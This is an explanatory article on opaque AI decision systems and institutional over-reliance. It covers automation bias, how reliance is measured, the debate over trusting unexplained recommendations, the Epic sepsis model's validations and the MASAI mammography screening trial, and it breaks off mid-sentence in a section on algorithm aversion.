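# Opaque AI systems and misplaced institutional confidence in their recommendations

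## What opacity, confidence and over-reliance mean

Governments, hospitals, banks and employers increasingly act on recommendations from AI systems whose workings their own staff cannot inspect. A recommendation here is any output that a person or body is formally free to accept or reject, such as a risk score, a flag on a file, a diagnosis or a written assessment. An opaque system, or black box, is one whose users cannot find out how it reached a given output. Psychologists, computer scientists, economists and lawyers have studied how people respond to such outputs. Much of their concern is about confidence that the evidence does not support, both in staff who follow wrong recommendations and in organisations that build their procedures around a system nobody has properly tested. People also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice, sometimes because nobody can explain it to them.

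In an invented example, a city benefits office buys software that gives every housing claim a fraud-risk score between 0 and 100. If the score is above 70, the caseworker's screen shows "investigate"; otherwise it shows "pay". The software gives no reasons for the score. The caseworker has the claim file, including payslips and the tenancy agreement, and is allowed to decide against the recommendation, which is called an override. An investigation freezes the claimant's money for weeks, so a mistaken "investigate" harms an honest claimant, and a mistaken "pay" costs the city money.

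### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a system may be opaque, any of which could affect the benefits office. The first is secrecy, where the vendor withholds the formula to protect it from competitors or to stop fraudsters gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, where the vendor hands over the code and documentation but nobody in the office can read them. The third is the complexity of the model. If a scoring model has been fitted to millions of past claims and combines hundreds of variables, there may be no step in the calculation that corresponds to a reason a caseworker would recognise. Burrell used a spam filter and a neural network for reading handwritten digits to show how this happens even when the code is open.

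The type of opacity matters because the remedies differ. A contract clause or a court order can end secrecy, and the office can hire a statistician if it lacks expertise, but neither does much about complexity.

A system can be opaque to some people and clear to others. A fraud score might be a sum of twelve weighted items, simple enough for a spreadsheet, and still be opaque to caseworkers because the contract forbids disclosure. The vendor's engineers would understand it perfectly. With a large neural network, even those engineers may be unable to explain why a particular claim scored 83. Anyone who blames a bad decision on opacity should be able to say who could not understand the system and why.

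Vendors often respond to complexity by adding a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output generated afterward. The office's screen might add a line such as "high score: recent change of address". That line may not match what the model computed. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects what determined the output. Language models now write many of these accounts as narrative explanations, which give the reasons in ordinary prose. These can also be unfaithful, however fluent they are, so a system that comes with explanations may still be opaque.

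### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of following a recommendation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation in defining trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A caseworker can distrust a fraud score and still click "accept". *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

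Confidence in a system and reliance on it are only loosely related. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with their tendency to follow the system's advice at r = 0.425, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to have lower trust scores, and one explained: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. A benefits office that surveys its staff's trust in the software will therefore learn rather little about what they do with its flags.

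Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. These labels depend on whether the recommendation was correct, which may not be known until months later, if ever, and they do not assign blame. A caseworker who reads the whole file, finds no problem and accepts a wrong recommendation has over-relied just as much as a colleague who accepted it without opening the file.

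Some researchers reject the case-by-case standard. Schemmer and colleagues describe an older view from automation research that defines appropriate reliance as whatever pattern gives the best overall results. On this view, if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, the person should always follow the machine. They accept this where the machine's errors are random, since nobody could pick them out. But errors are often systematic. If the fraud score is wrong about most claimants with two employers, an attentive caseworker can learn to spot those claims and get better results by judging each case.

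### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other available evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The term came from 1990s aviation psychology. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes four years of work with Kathleen Mosier on what their two groups had been calling "automation bias", and sets out two kinds of error it leads to.

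A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, the caseworker opens an investigation although the payslips are in order. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a forged tenancy agreement goes through on a low score. In the benefits office, both errors leave a record because the screen always shows either "pay" or "investigate". Many systems only raise alerts, so an omission error leaves nothing in their logs.

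Skitka tested both errors on 80 undergraduates in a simulated flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Half the students had an automated aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate, so the right policy was to believe the gauges.

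Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Although the aid produced errors that people working without it hardly ever made, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

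These students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it gave notice of about 81% of events when it gave notice of 94%. They followed it anyway, even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be right. This makes it hard to equate over-reliance with excessive trust.

The exact rates come from undergraduates using a joystick and should not be generalized far, for example to airline crews, but the basic pattern seems to hold more widely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors. It also found that experts as well as novices become complacent, paying less attention to an automated task when manual tasks compete for it, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

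### A caseworker's error and an office's

Over-reliance is a fault in how a person decides a case, while misplaced institutional confidence is a fault in an organisation whose rules, staffing or decisions assume that a system is more reliable than the organisation has evidence for. A benefits office shows this confidence if it allots four minutes per file, or drops its own income check because "the software covers that", without having compared the software's scores with the outcomes of its own claims.

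Whether a caseworker over-relied on a recommendation depends on whether it was wrong, but misplaced institutional confidence depends on what evidence the office had. If an office buys a system because of a sales brochure, its confidence is misplaced even if the system turns out to be excellent.

Individual over-reliance and misplaced institutional confidence can each occur without the other. Suppose the office has tested the score carefully on local claims and staffed itself accordingly. A caseworker may still over-rely on the score by accepting a flag that the payslips plainly contradict. Conversely, sceptical caseworkers may catch bad flags every day while the head office plans next year's redundancies around an accuracy figure that nobody has checked. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related distinction between user,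 technical and organisational causes of automation bias. The organisational causes include incentives that discourage staff from checking, which individual vigilance cannot fix.

The caseworkers also serve as the office's human oversight, meaning people whose job is to monitor a system and who have the power to correct or stop it. An institution that cites its human oversight as a safeguard is making a testable claim about what errors those people catch.

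### Measuring reliance

The rate at which staff agree with the system is the easiest measure to collect, but it is nearly useless alone. A reviewer who agrees 97% of the time might be checking every recommendation carefully or not checking at all. The simplest improvement is to calculate the acceptance rate separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. To do this, the office needs to know which recommendations were correct. It can fully investigate a random sample of claims, or it can use seeded errors, where testers insert recommendations they know are wrong to see whether reviewers catch them.

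Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a year and the software is right on 900 of them. In the first year, caseworkers accept 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. In the second year, they accept 98% of the right ones and 92% of the wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 claims | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 855 | 882 |
| Right advice overridden | 45 | 18 |
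| Wrong advice accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Wrong advice overridden (errors caught) | 20 | 8 |
| Agreement with the system | 935 | 974 |
| Right final decisions | 875 | 890 |

In the second year, right decisions rose from 875 to 890, which would please a manager with an accuracy target, but the caseworkers got worse at checking the system's advice. They caught 8 errors, down from 20. The gap between how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, a rough gauge of whether they can tell the two apart, shrank from 15 percentage points to 6. Accuracy rose because they interfered less with a system that is usually right. A manager could not have detected the decline in checking from the accuracy figure or the agreement figure alone.

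In both years the office would also have made more correct decisions, 900, without caseworkers. But that count gives a frozen rent payment the same weight as a missed fraud. If most of the errors caseworkers caught would have stopped payments to honest claimants, catching 20 might be worth 45 needless overrides. The accuracy figure cannot settle whether it is, so the office would have to decide that openly.

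Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues give the general result behind the example. Let *a* be the share of yes-or-no cases in which the system is right, and *A* the share of its recommendations that reviewers accept. If the reviewers have no ability to tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*.

With *a* = 0.9, this comes to 0.1 + 0.8*A*. Each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.8 of a point of accuracy, even if reviewers give the cases no thought, up to 90% when they accept everything. Doing better than the system alone, which researchers call complementarity, requires reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. At *a* = 0.9, this is arithmetically impossible for reviewers who accept fewer than 80% of recommendations.

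The same framework includes an index of reliance quality, from 0 to 1, which places the achieved accuracy within the range attainable at a given acceptance rate. The index is a sensible correction for the effect just described, but the benefits office scores 0.31 in both years despite catching fewer errors in the second. When reviewers accept more recommendations than are correct, the index reduces to the share of overrides that were justified, and 20 out of 65 is the same proportion as 8 out of 26. An office tracking only this index would miss the rise in uncaught errors from 80 to 92, so it still needs to report how many errors reviewers caught out of the total.

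Real experiments can show a milder version of the same divergence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

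Schemmer and colleagues stress that split acceptance rates cannot separate advice that changed someone's mind from advice that matched what they already thought. In the first year, caseworkers accepted 80 wrong recommendations. Without the software, they might have got all 80 cases wrong anyway, or they might have decided 30 of them correctly. The acceptance rate is 80% either way, but the software made decisions worse only if the caseworkers would have got those 30 right.

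The before-and-after design addresses this. The person decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. In a yes-or-no task the informative cases are those where the first judgement and the advice disagree; as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nothing about reliance follows from a case in which they agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios on the disagreements:

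- *Relative AI reliance* takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* takes the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

If caseworkers gave up 30 correct judgements because of wrong scores and kept 20 despite them, their relative self-reliance is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If they would have made every error they accepted even without the score, it is 20 out of 20, or 100%.

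Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. These people rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes and mostly kept their own answers when the advice was wrong, so under-reliance was the larger problem. Their accuracy was 55.5% before advice and 53.9% after it. The advice did so little good partly because the experimenters chose reviews on which the classifier, normally 86% accurate, was right exactly half the time. Experimenters need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but staff in an office whose system errs one time in ten would see far fewer, so the percentages should not carry over.

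Before-and-after tests also have a practical problem. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many workplaces never collect an independent first judgement, and that people may anchor on their first answer once they have given it. The caseworker in the example sees the score as soon as the file opens, so a before-and-after test would measure how they behave under a procedure the office does not use.

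Researchers have largely settled on a before-and-after or multi-step procedure for measuring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured it by behaviour, and 20 of those used such a procedure. Researchers agree less on what to compute. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported plain accuracy, 13 an over-reliance measure, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance.

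The formulas for over-reliance rest on incompatible definitions. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three views. Ten studies take the "traditional" view, which compares the final decision with the correct answer and the advice. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view, which covers only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Suppose a caseworker wrongly suspects fraud, the system wrongly recommends investigating, and the investigation goes ahead. This is over-reliance on the traditional view, but it is excluded on the appropriateness view because the caseworker and the system agreed from the start. On the dominance view, a person's switch from a wrong answer to a right one is "beneficial over-reliance", a term most readers would find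 contradictory. If over-reliance is reported as 40% in one experiment and 25% in another, the difference may be due only to the definitions used.

Perfect appropriate reliance is usually impossible, because the file and the score together may not contain enough information to expose a given error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, uses a fairer upper benchmark, which is the performance somebody would achieve by optimally combining the person's own prediction with the system's recommendation. The lower benchmark is the performance from using either one alone. If the best possible combination would yield only 910 right decisions out of 1,000, caseworkers who reach 890 have fallen short by 20, and it makes little sense to fault them for the other 90.

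Most of the evidence behind these measures comes from people with no stake in the task. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system instead of building one. The experiments also focus on single encounters, whereas a caseworker uses the same software every day for years and changes habits along the way. Nearly all the measures assume an answer that is simply right or wrong, such as a fraud flag. But a language model's two-page assessment of a claimant may be accurate in its first half and mistaken in its second. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had barely begun to work out what appropriate reliance on such a document would look like, let alone how to score it.

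## When confidence in an unexplained recommendation is justified

The caseworker whose screen shows a fraud score of 83 has to decide what to do about it today, without knowing how the software arrived at the number. Philosophers have argued for years over whether someone in that position may simply go along with it. Most of them write about medicine, but the argument carries over to a benefits office without much change. In its plainest form it runs:

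1. A person who makes a decision that could seriously harm someone needs reasons for it.
2. An opaque system gives a recommendation without reasons.
3. So nobody may responsibly act on such a recommendation alone.

The first premise reflects what people expect of human experts. A physician can ask a specialist whether a particular finding changed the diagnosis, and expects an answer based on how the disease works. A claimant whose rent money the office has frozen can also ask why, and "you scored 83" does not explain the decision. Reasons let the claimant dispute the decision and let a supervisor see whether it was careless.

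The second premise is close to true by definition, but "reasons" can mean two things. A reason can be a fact about the claim itself, such as payslips that show undeclared income. It can also be evidence for trusting the software, such as a record of scores above 80 usually turning out to be fraud. An opaque system offers no facts about the claim, but its record may still be good evidence. Most people who reject the conclusion think a good enough record is reason enough.

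### Tested results without a known mechanism

Doctors rely on records of this sort all the time. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody is sure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should treat machine learning in the same way. As Ratti and Zuchowski recount in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, London thinks medical knowledge is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", and that doctors deal with this by testing treatments in trials. A hospital could also test a diagnostic system on a particular task and, if it passed, rely on it for that task.

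The history of medicine also gives some reason to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. Many researchers expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who did not, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

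*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a general theory of when such confidence is justified, called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In the paper's example, medical staff use an opaque program to calculate chemotherapy doses. They may believe today's dose is right because the program is reliable, even though nobody can retrace the calculation. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the program, and Durán and Jongsma take four sources of it from earlier work on computer simulations: comparison with known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement.

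Durán and Jongsma doubt that looking inside the system would add much. Suppose a hospital buys a second program that explains the first one with heatmaps. The heatmaps are appealing, but the staff need grounds for thinking that they match what the first program did, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether transparency is needed. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the pair elsewhere call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which would again rule out fully opaque systems. Durán and Jongsma's argument is more consistent if transparency is one useful kind of evidence among several.

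Even a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Durán and Jongsma point out that one doctor might give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, even though both believe the program and put safety first. The software in the benefits office hides this decision about how to act. Somebody chose to have the screen show "investigate" for scores above 70, and that threshold determines how many honest claimants the office will investigate. Véliz and colleagues have the same worry about treatment recommendations, which may contain judgements about pain or length of life that neither doctor nor patient can see.

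### From a good average to the case at hand

A record of reliability describes many people over some past period, but the caseworker is dealing with one claimant now, and conditions may have changed since then. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has correctly learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The program still treats doubtful scans from that area as serious cancer, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. The error is hard to notice because a patient who had a needless operation looks much like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose it. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change how they work as they take in new data.

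Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two meanings of "reliable". A drug trial shows that a drug works at a certain dose, in certain patients, alongside certain other treatments. They call this ensemble-reliability. A doctor with a new patient needs use-reliability, which depends on how closely the patient's circumstances match those of the trial. A program that learned to recognise COVID-19 by its early symptoms could have passed every test at the time and then failed as the virus mutated. Opacity makes such a failure harder to foresee, since nobody knows which symptoms the program uses.

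Even if nothing changes, another difficulty remains because every person belongs to many groups with different averages. Suppose 60% of past claims scoring above 80 were fraudulent, but only 10% of claims from people with two employers were. The claimant scored 83 and has two employers, and the office has seen too few claims with both features to work out a rate. The data do not determine whether her chance of fraud is 60%, 10% or something else. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, reject the suggestion that neural networks avoid this problem, because equally accurate networks often disagree about the same individuals.

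Their main result, which is more encouraging, is that an office can shrink the set of people about whom two well-tested models seriously disagree by repeatedly checking the cases where they differ. Suppose two fraud models are both right on average in every group the office has checked, but disagree about many claimants. The office can collect all the claims that model A rates at least 20 points higher than model B. The models' average predictions for these claims must also differ by at least 20 points, so they can't both match the actual fraud rate. Say there are 200 such claims, with an average predicted chance of fraud of 70% from A and 30% from B. If investigators find fraud in 64 of them, or 32%, model A is wrong about this group, however good its record elsewhere, and its makers can correct it. The office still won't learn the probability of fraud for any one of these claimants, since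 32% is another group average.

None of this is unique to opaque systems. A fraud checklist that anyone can read and an experienced caseworker's hunch also rest on group averages. But opacity prevents staff from knowing what a score has already counted. Suppose the claimant moved three times last year to escape a violent partner. If the caseworker knows that the moves raised her score, he can discount it. If he doesn't, he may discount a score that was high for some other reason, or accept one that rested entirely on the moves. This drawback is greatest where staff know things about people that the software does not.

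### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop adding explanations to black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score that a person can add up. She thinks these models are seldom less accurate, despite the usual complaint, when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of earlier claims. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. She also argues that people who can read a model find mistakes in its data, and that correcting these can make the model more accurate.

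Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than the alternatives. It rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed to be admitted. Caruana's group preferred a more transparent model in which they could correct the weight on asthma.

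Critics draw another lesson from the asthma case. The score correctly predicted who would die under normal hospital care and misled only as a guide to who needed care, so they argue that the developers should have tested the system on the decision it was meant for and forbidden other uses. They add that a readable model might even do harm if doctors mistake a plausible-looking weight for a cause. These objections have some merit, but a proper test would have meant withholding intensive care from some asthmatics, whereas a doctor who can read the weight sees the problem before anyone is hurt.

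Some critics have called a preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice" where it reduces accuracy, because patients suffer when a weaker model misses a diagnosis. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against this charge. *The Allure of Simplicity* also favours interpretability by design over post-hoc explanation and reliabilism. It treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it stops people from judging whether a system will work elsewhere, or from combining a clinician's judgement with the machine's. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of having AI. But their argument about a second, equally obscure program does not apply to Rudin's proposal, because a list of rules needs no second program to explain it.

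The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data. A mammogram consists of millions of pixels rather than meaningful columns, and no short rule about pixels would mean anything to a radiologist. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but the software in the largest screening trial so far is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The gap is wider for language. Nobody has a list of rules that can produce a sensible written assessment of a tenancy agreement, so an office that wants one has to use an opaque system or do without. For tables, institutions can choose between readable and opaque models, and one of the most common prediction models in American hospitals has recently moved from a readable form to an unreadable one.

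### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

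Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, in what they called its first independent validation. Its AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold their hospital used, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one. The model flagged just 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated in time.

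The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference in accuracy to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after doctors had acted, when an alert is of little use.

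In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an Epic spokesperson responded that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's low threshold suited a team that wanted to flag as many possible cases as it could. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would not have changed the 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could look up the full formula and its inputs.

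The model is an awkward example of a dangerous black box because its first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so complexity was not what kept clinicians from understanding it. One input, antibiotics, was even a clue to what was wrong, since a patient is often on antibiotics because a doctor already suspects infection. A statistician reading the formula might well have asked about that, but only a comparison with patients' records showed how badly the model performed.

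Results from later tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the first version, from worse than chance to good. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

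In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can fit to its own patients. It is built from hundreds of small decision trees that nobody could follow by hand. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four, and this time Epic's own figures were about right.

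| Version | Who measured it, and where | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic's documents | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Outside researchers, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| First | Outside researchers, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Outside researchers, the same four systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second | Mass General Brigham, scores hidden from staff | 0.85–0.94 |

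We can't tell how much of the gain came from the trees, because Epic also changed how it defined sepsis and all four systems had tuned the new version to local patients. A logistic regression with the same changes might have done nearly as well. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Rudin than it appears, even though the data are tabular and the less readable model performed better.

One worry about these figures is that alerts can create the cases they predict, because the researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues answer that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham by running the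 model silently on 198,494 visits. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition they had trained the model on, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis.

False alarms remain common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at the four health systems had sepsis. The score needed to reach that 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get very different results. Neither study measured whether patients fared any better. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. It may work tolerably in some of their hospitals, but organisations that have never checked cannot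 know whether it works in theirs.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers tested an opaque system much more thoroughly in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in the MASAI trial to standard double reading or reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

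An earlier analysis of the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support. A higher detection rate can be misleading, because screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000).

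The trial was designed to test whether AI support was worse by more than 20%, and it showed that it was not. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but the difference is 11 women out of nearly 106,000 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, also calls it nonsignificant.

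Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 420 and 355 with interval cancers included. Because women were assigned at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer, so most of the 65 extra are probably tumours that would otherwise have come to light at a later screening, or never. Early detection helps women whose tumours would have been found later and harms those whose tumours would never have come to light, but both kinds of detection raise sensitivity. The European panel views the additional detections favourably, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Two years of follow-up is too short to show whether the panel is right, and the trial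 has not reported deaths.

Even so, this is far better evidence than any hospital had for the sepsis model in 2018, although Transpara is harder to interpret. Hospitals could look up the formula for the sepsis model, which disappointed, but nobody can trace how Transpara's network turns pixels into a score. Trials of AI in other screening programmes have also had favourable results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of two radiologists with software did not lower detection in ScreenTrustCAD, and that radiologists with AI support found 13.8% more cancers in a Korean study.

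MASAI justifies confidence only in the arrangement it tested, in which at least one radiologist read every examination. ecancer reports that the trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic that let the software clear low-risk images by itself would need other evidence. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

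### What a track record has to contain

Epic's own figures were far too high for Michigan in 2021 and about right in 2026, and a hospital could not have known beforehand whether they were accurate. Someone other than the seller must therefore test the system, and the test must measure something that matters to the decision. For the sepsis model, that means patients whose sepsis doctors had not yet noticed, and for the benefits office, it means frauds that an investigation confirmed, not just claims that the office stopped.

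The people in the test must also resemble the people the organisation deals with, and a good overall result can be weak evidence about some groups of them. Suppose the benefits office fully investigates 300 randomly chosen recommendations and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 correct results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* passes 1%. The office can therefore be fairly confident that the software errs in fewer than 1 in 100 claims. But if only 20 of the 300 claimants had two employers, the same calculation for that group allows an error rate of up to 14%, so a caseworker handling such a claim has much weaker evidence than the head office thinks.

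A track record also goes out of date, sometimes because the vendor has improved the product. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 and found that the newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. This is probably an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second radiologist, and MASAI did not test that change. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has called for continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such tools, because their effect may differ between regions and over time.

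Finally, how a system fails matters as well as how often. Image classifiers sometimes learn shortcuts, such as an irrelevant mark that appeared on many of the cancer scans, and then make mistakes that no radiologist would make or expect. A doctor can allow for a colleague's known weak points but may have no idea where to look for the software's. Some failures are easy to plan around once someone has found them. Epic warns hospitals that its second model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of the patients who developed sepsis at Michigan did so within that hour and without a blood count, so a low score for a patient who has just arrived should not reassure a nurse there.

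## Why people defer to a system they cannot inspect

There is little evidence for the popular claim that people over-rely on AI systems simply because they don't understand them and assume that something clever lies behind the output. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, summarises earlier research suggesting that complexity tends to lower trust, because users struggle to follow what the system is doing. Reliability influences trust more than anything else, and a system's first failure can damage that trust badly.

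The same review reports that people over-rely more on recommendations that are hard to check, as those from opaque systems often are. These findings are compatible, since a caseworker who distrusts a score may still accept it if checking it would take an hour. Opacity could therefore increase over-reliance without increasing trust.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two older series of experiments came to opposite conclusions about how people treat advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do based on their admissions data. Beforehand, some participants watched a statistical model make practice forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or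 a human's. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less easily than a person's.

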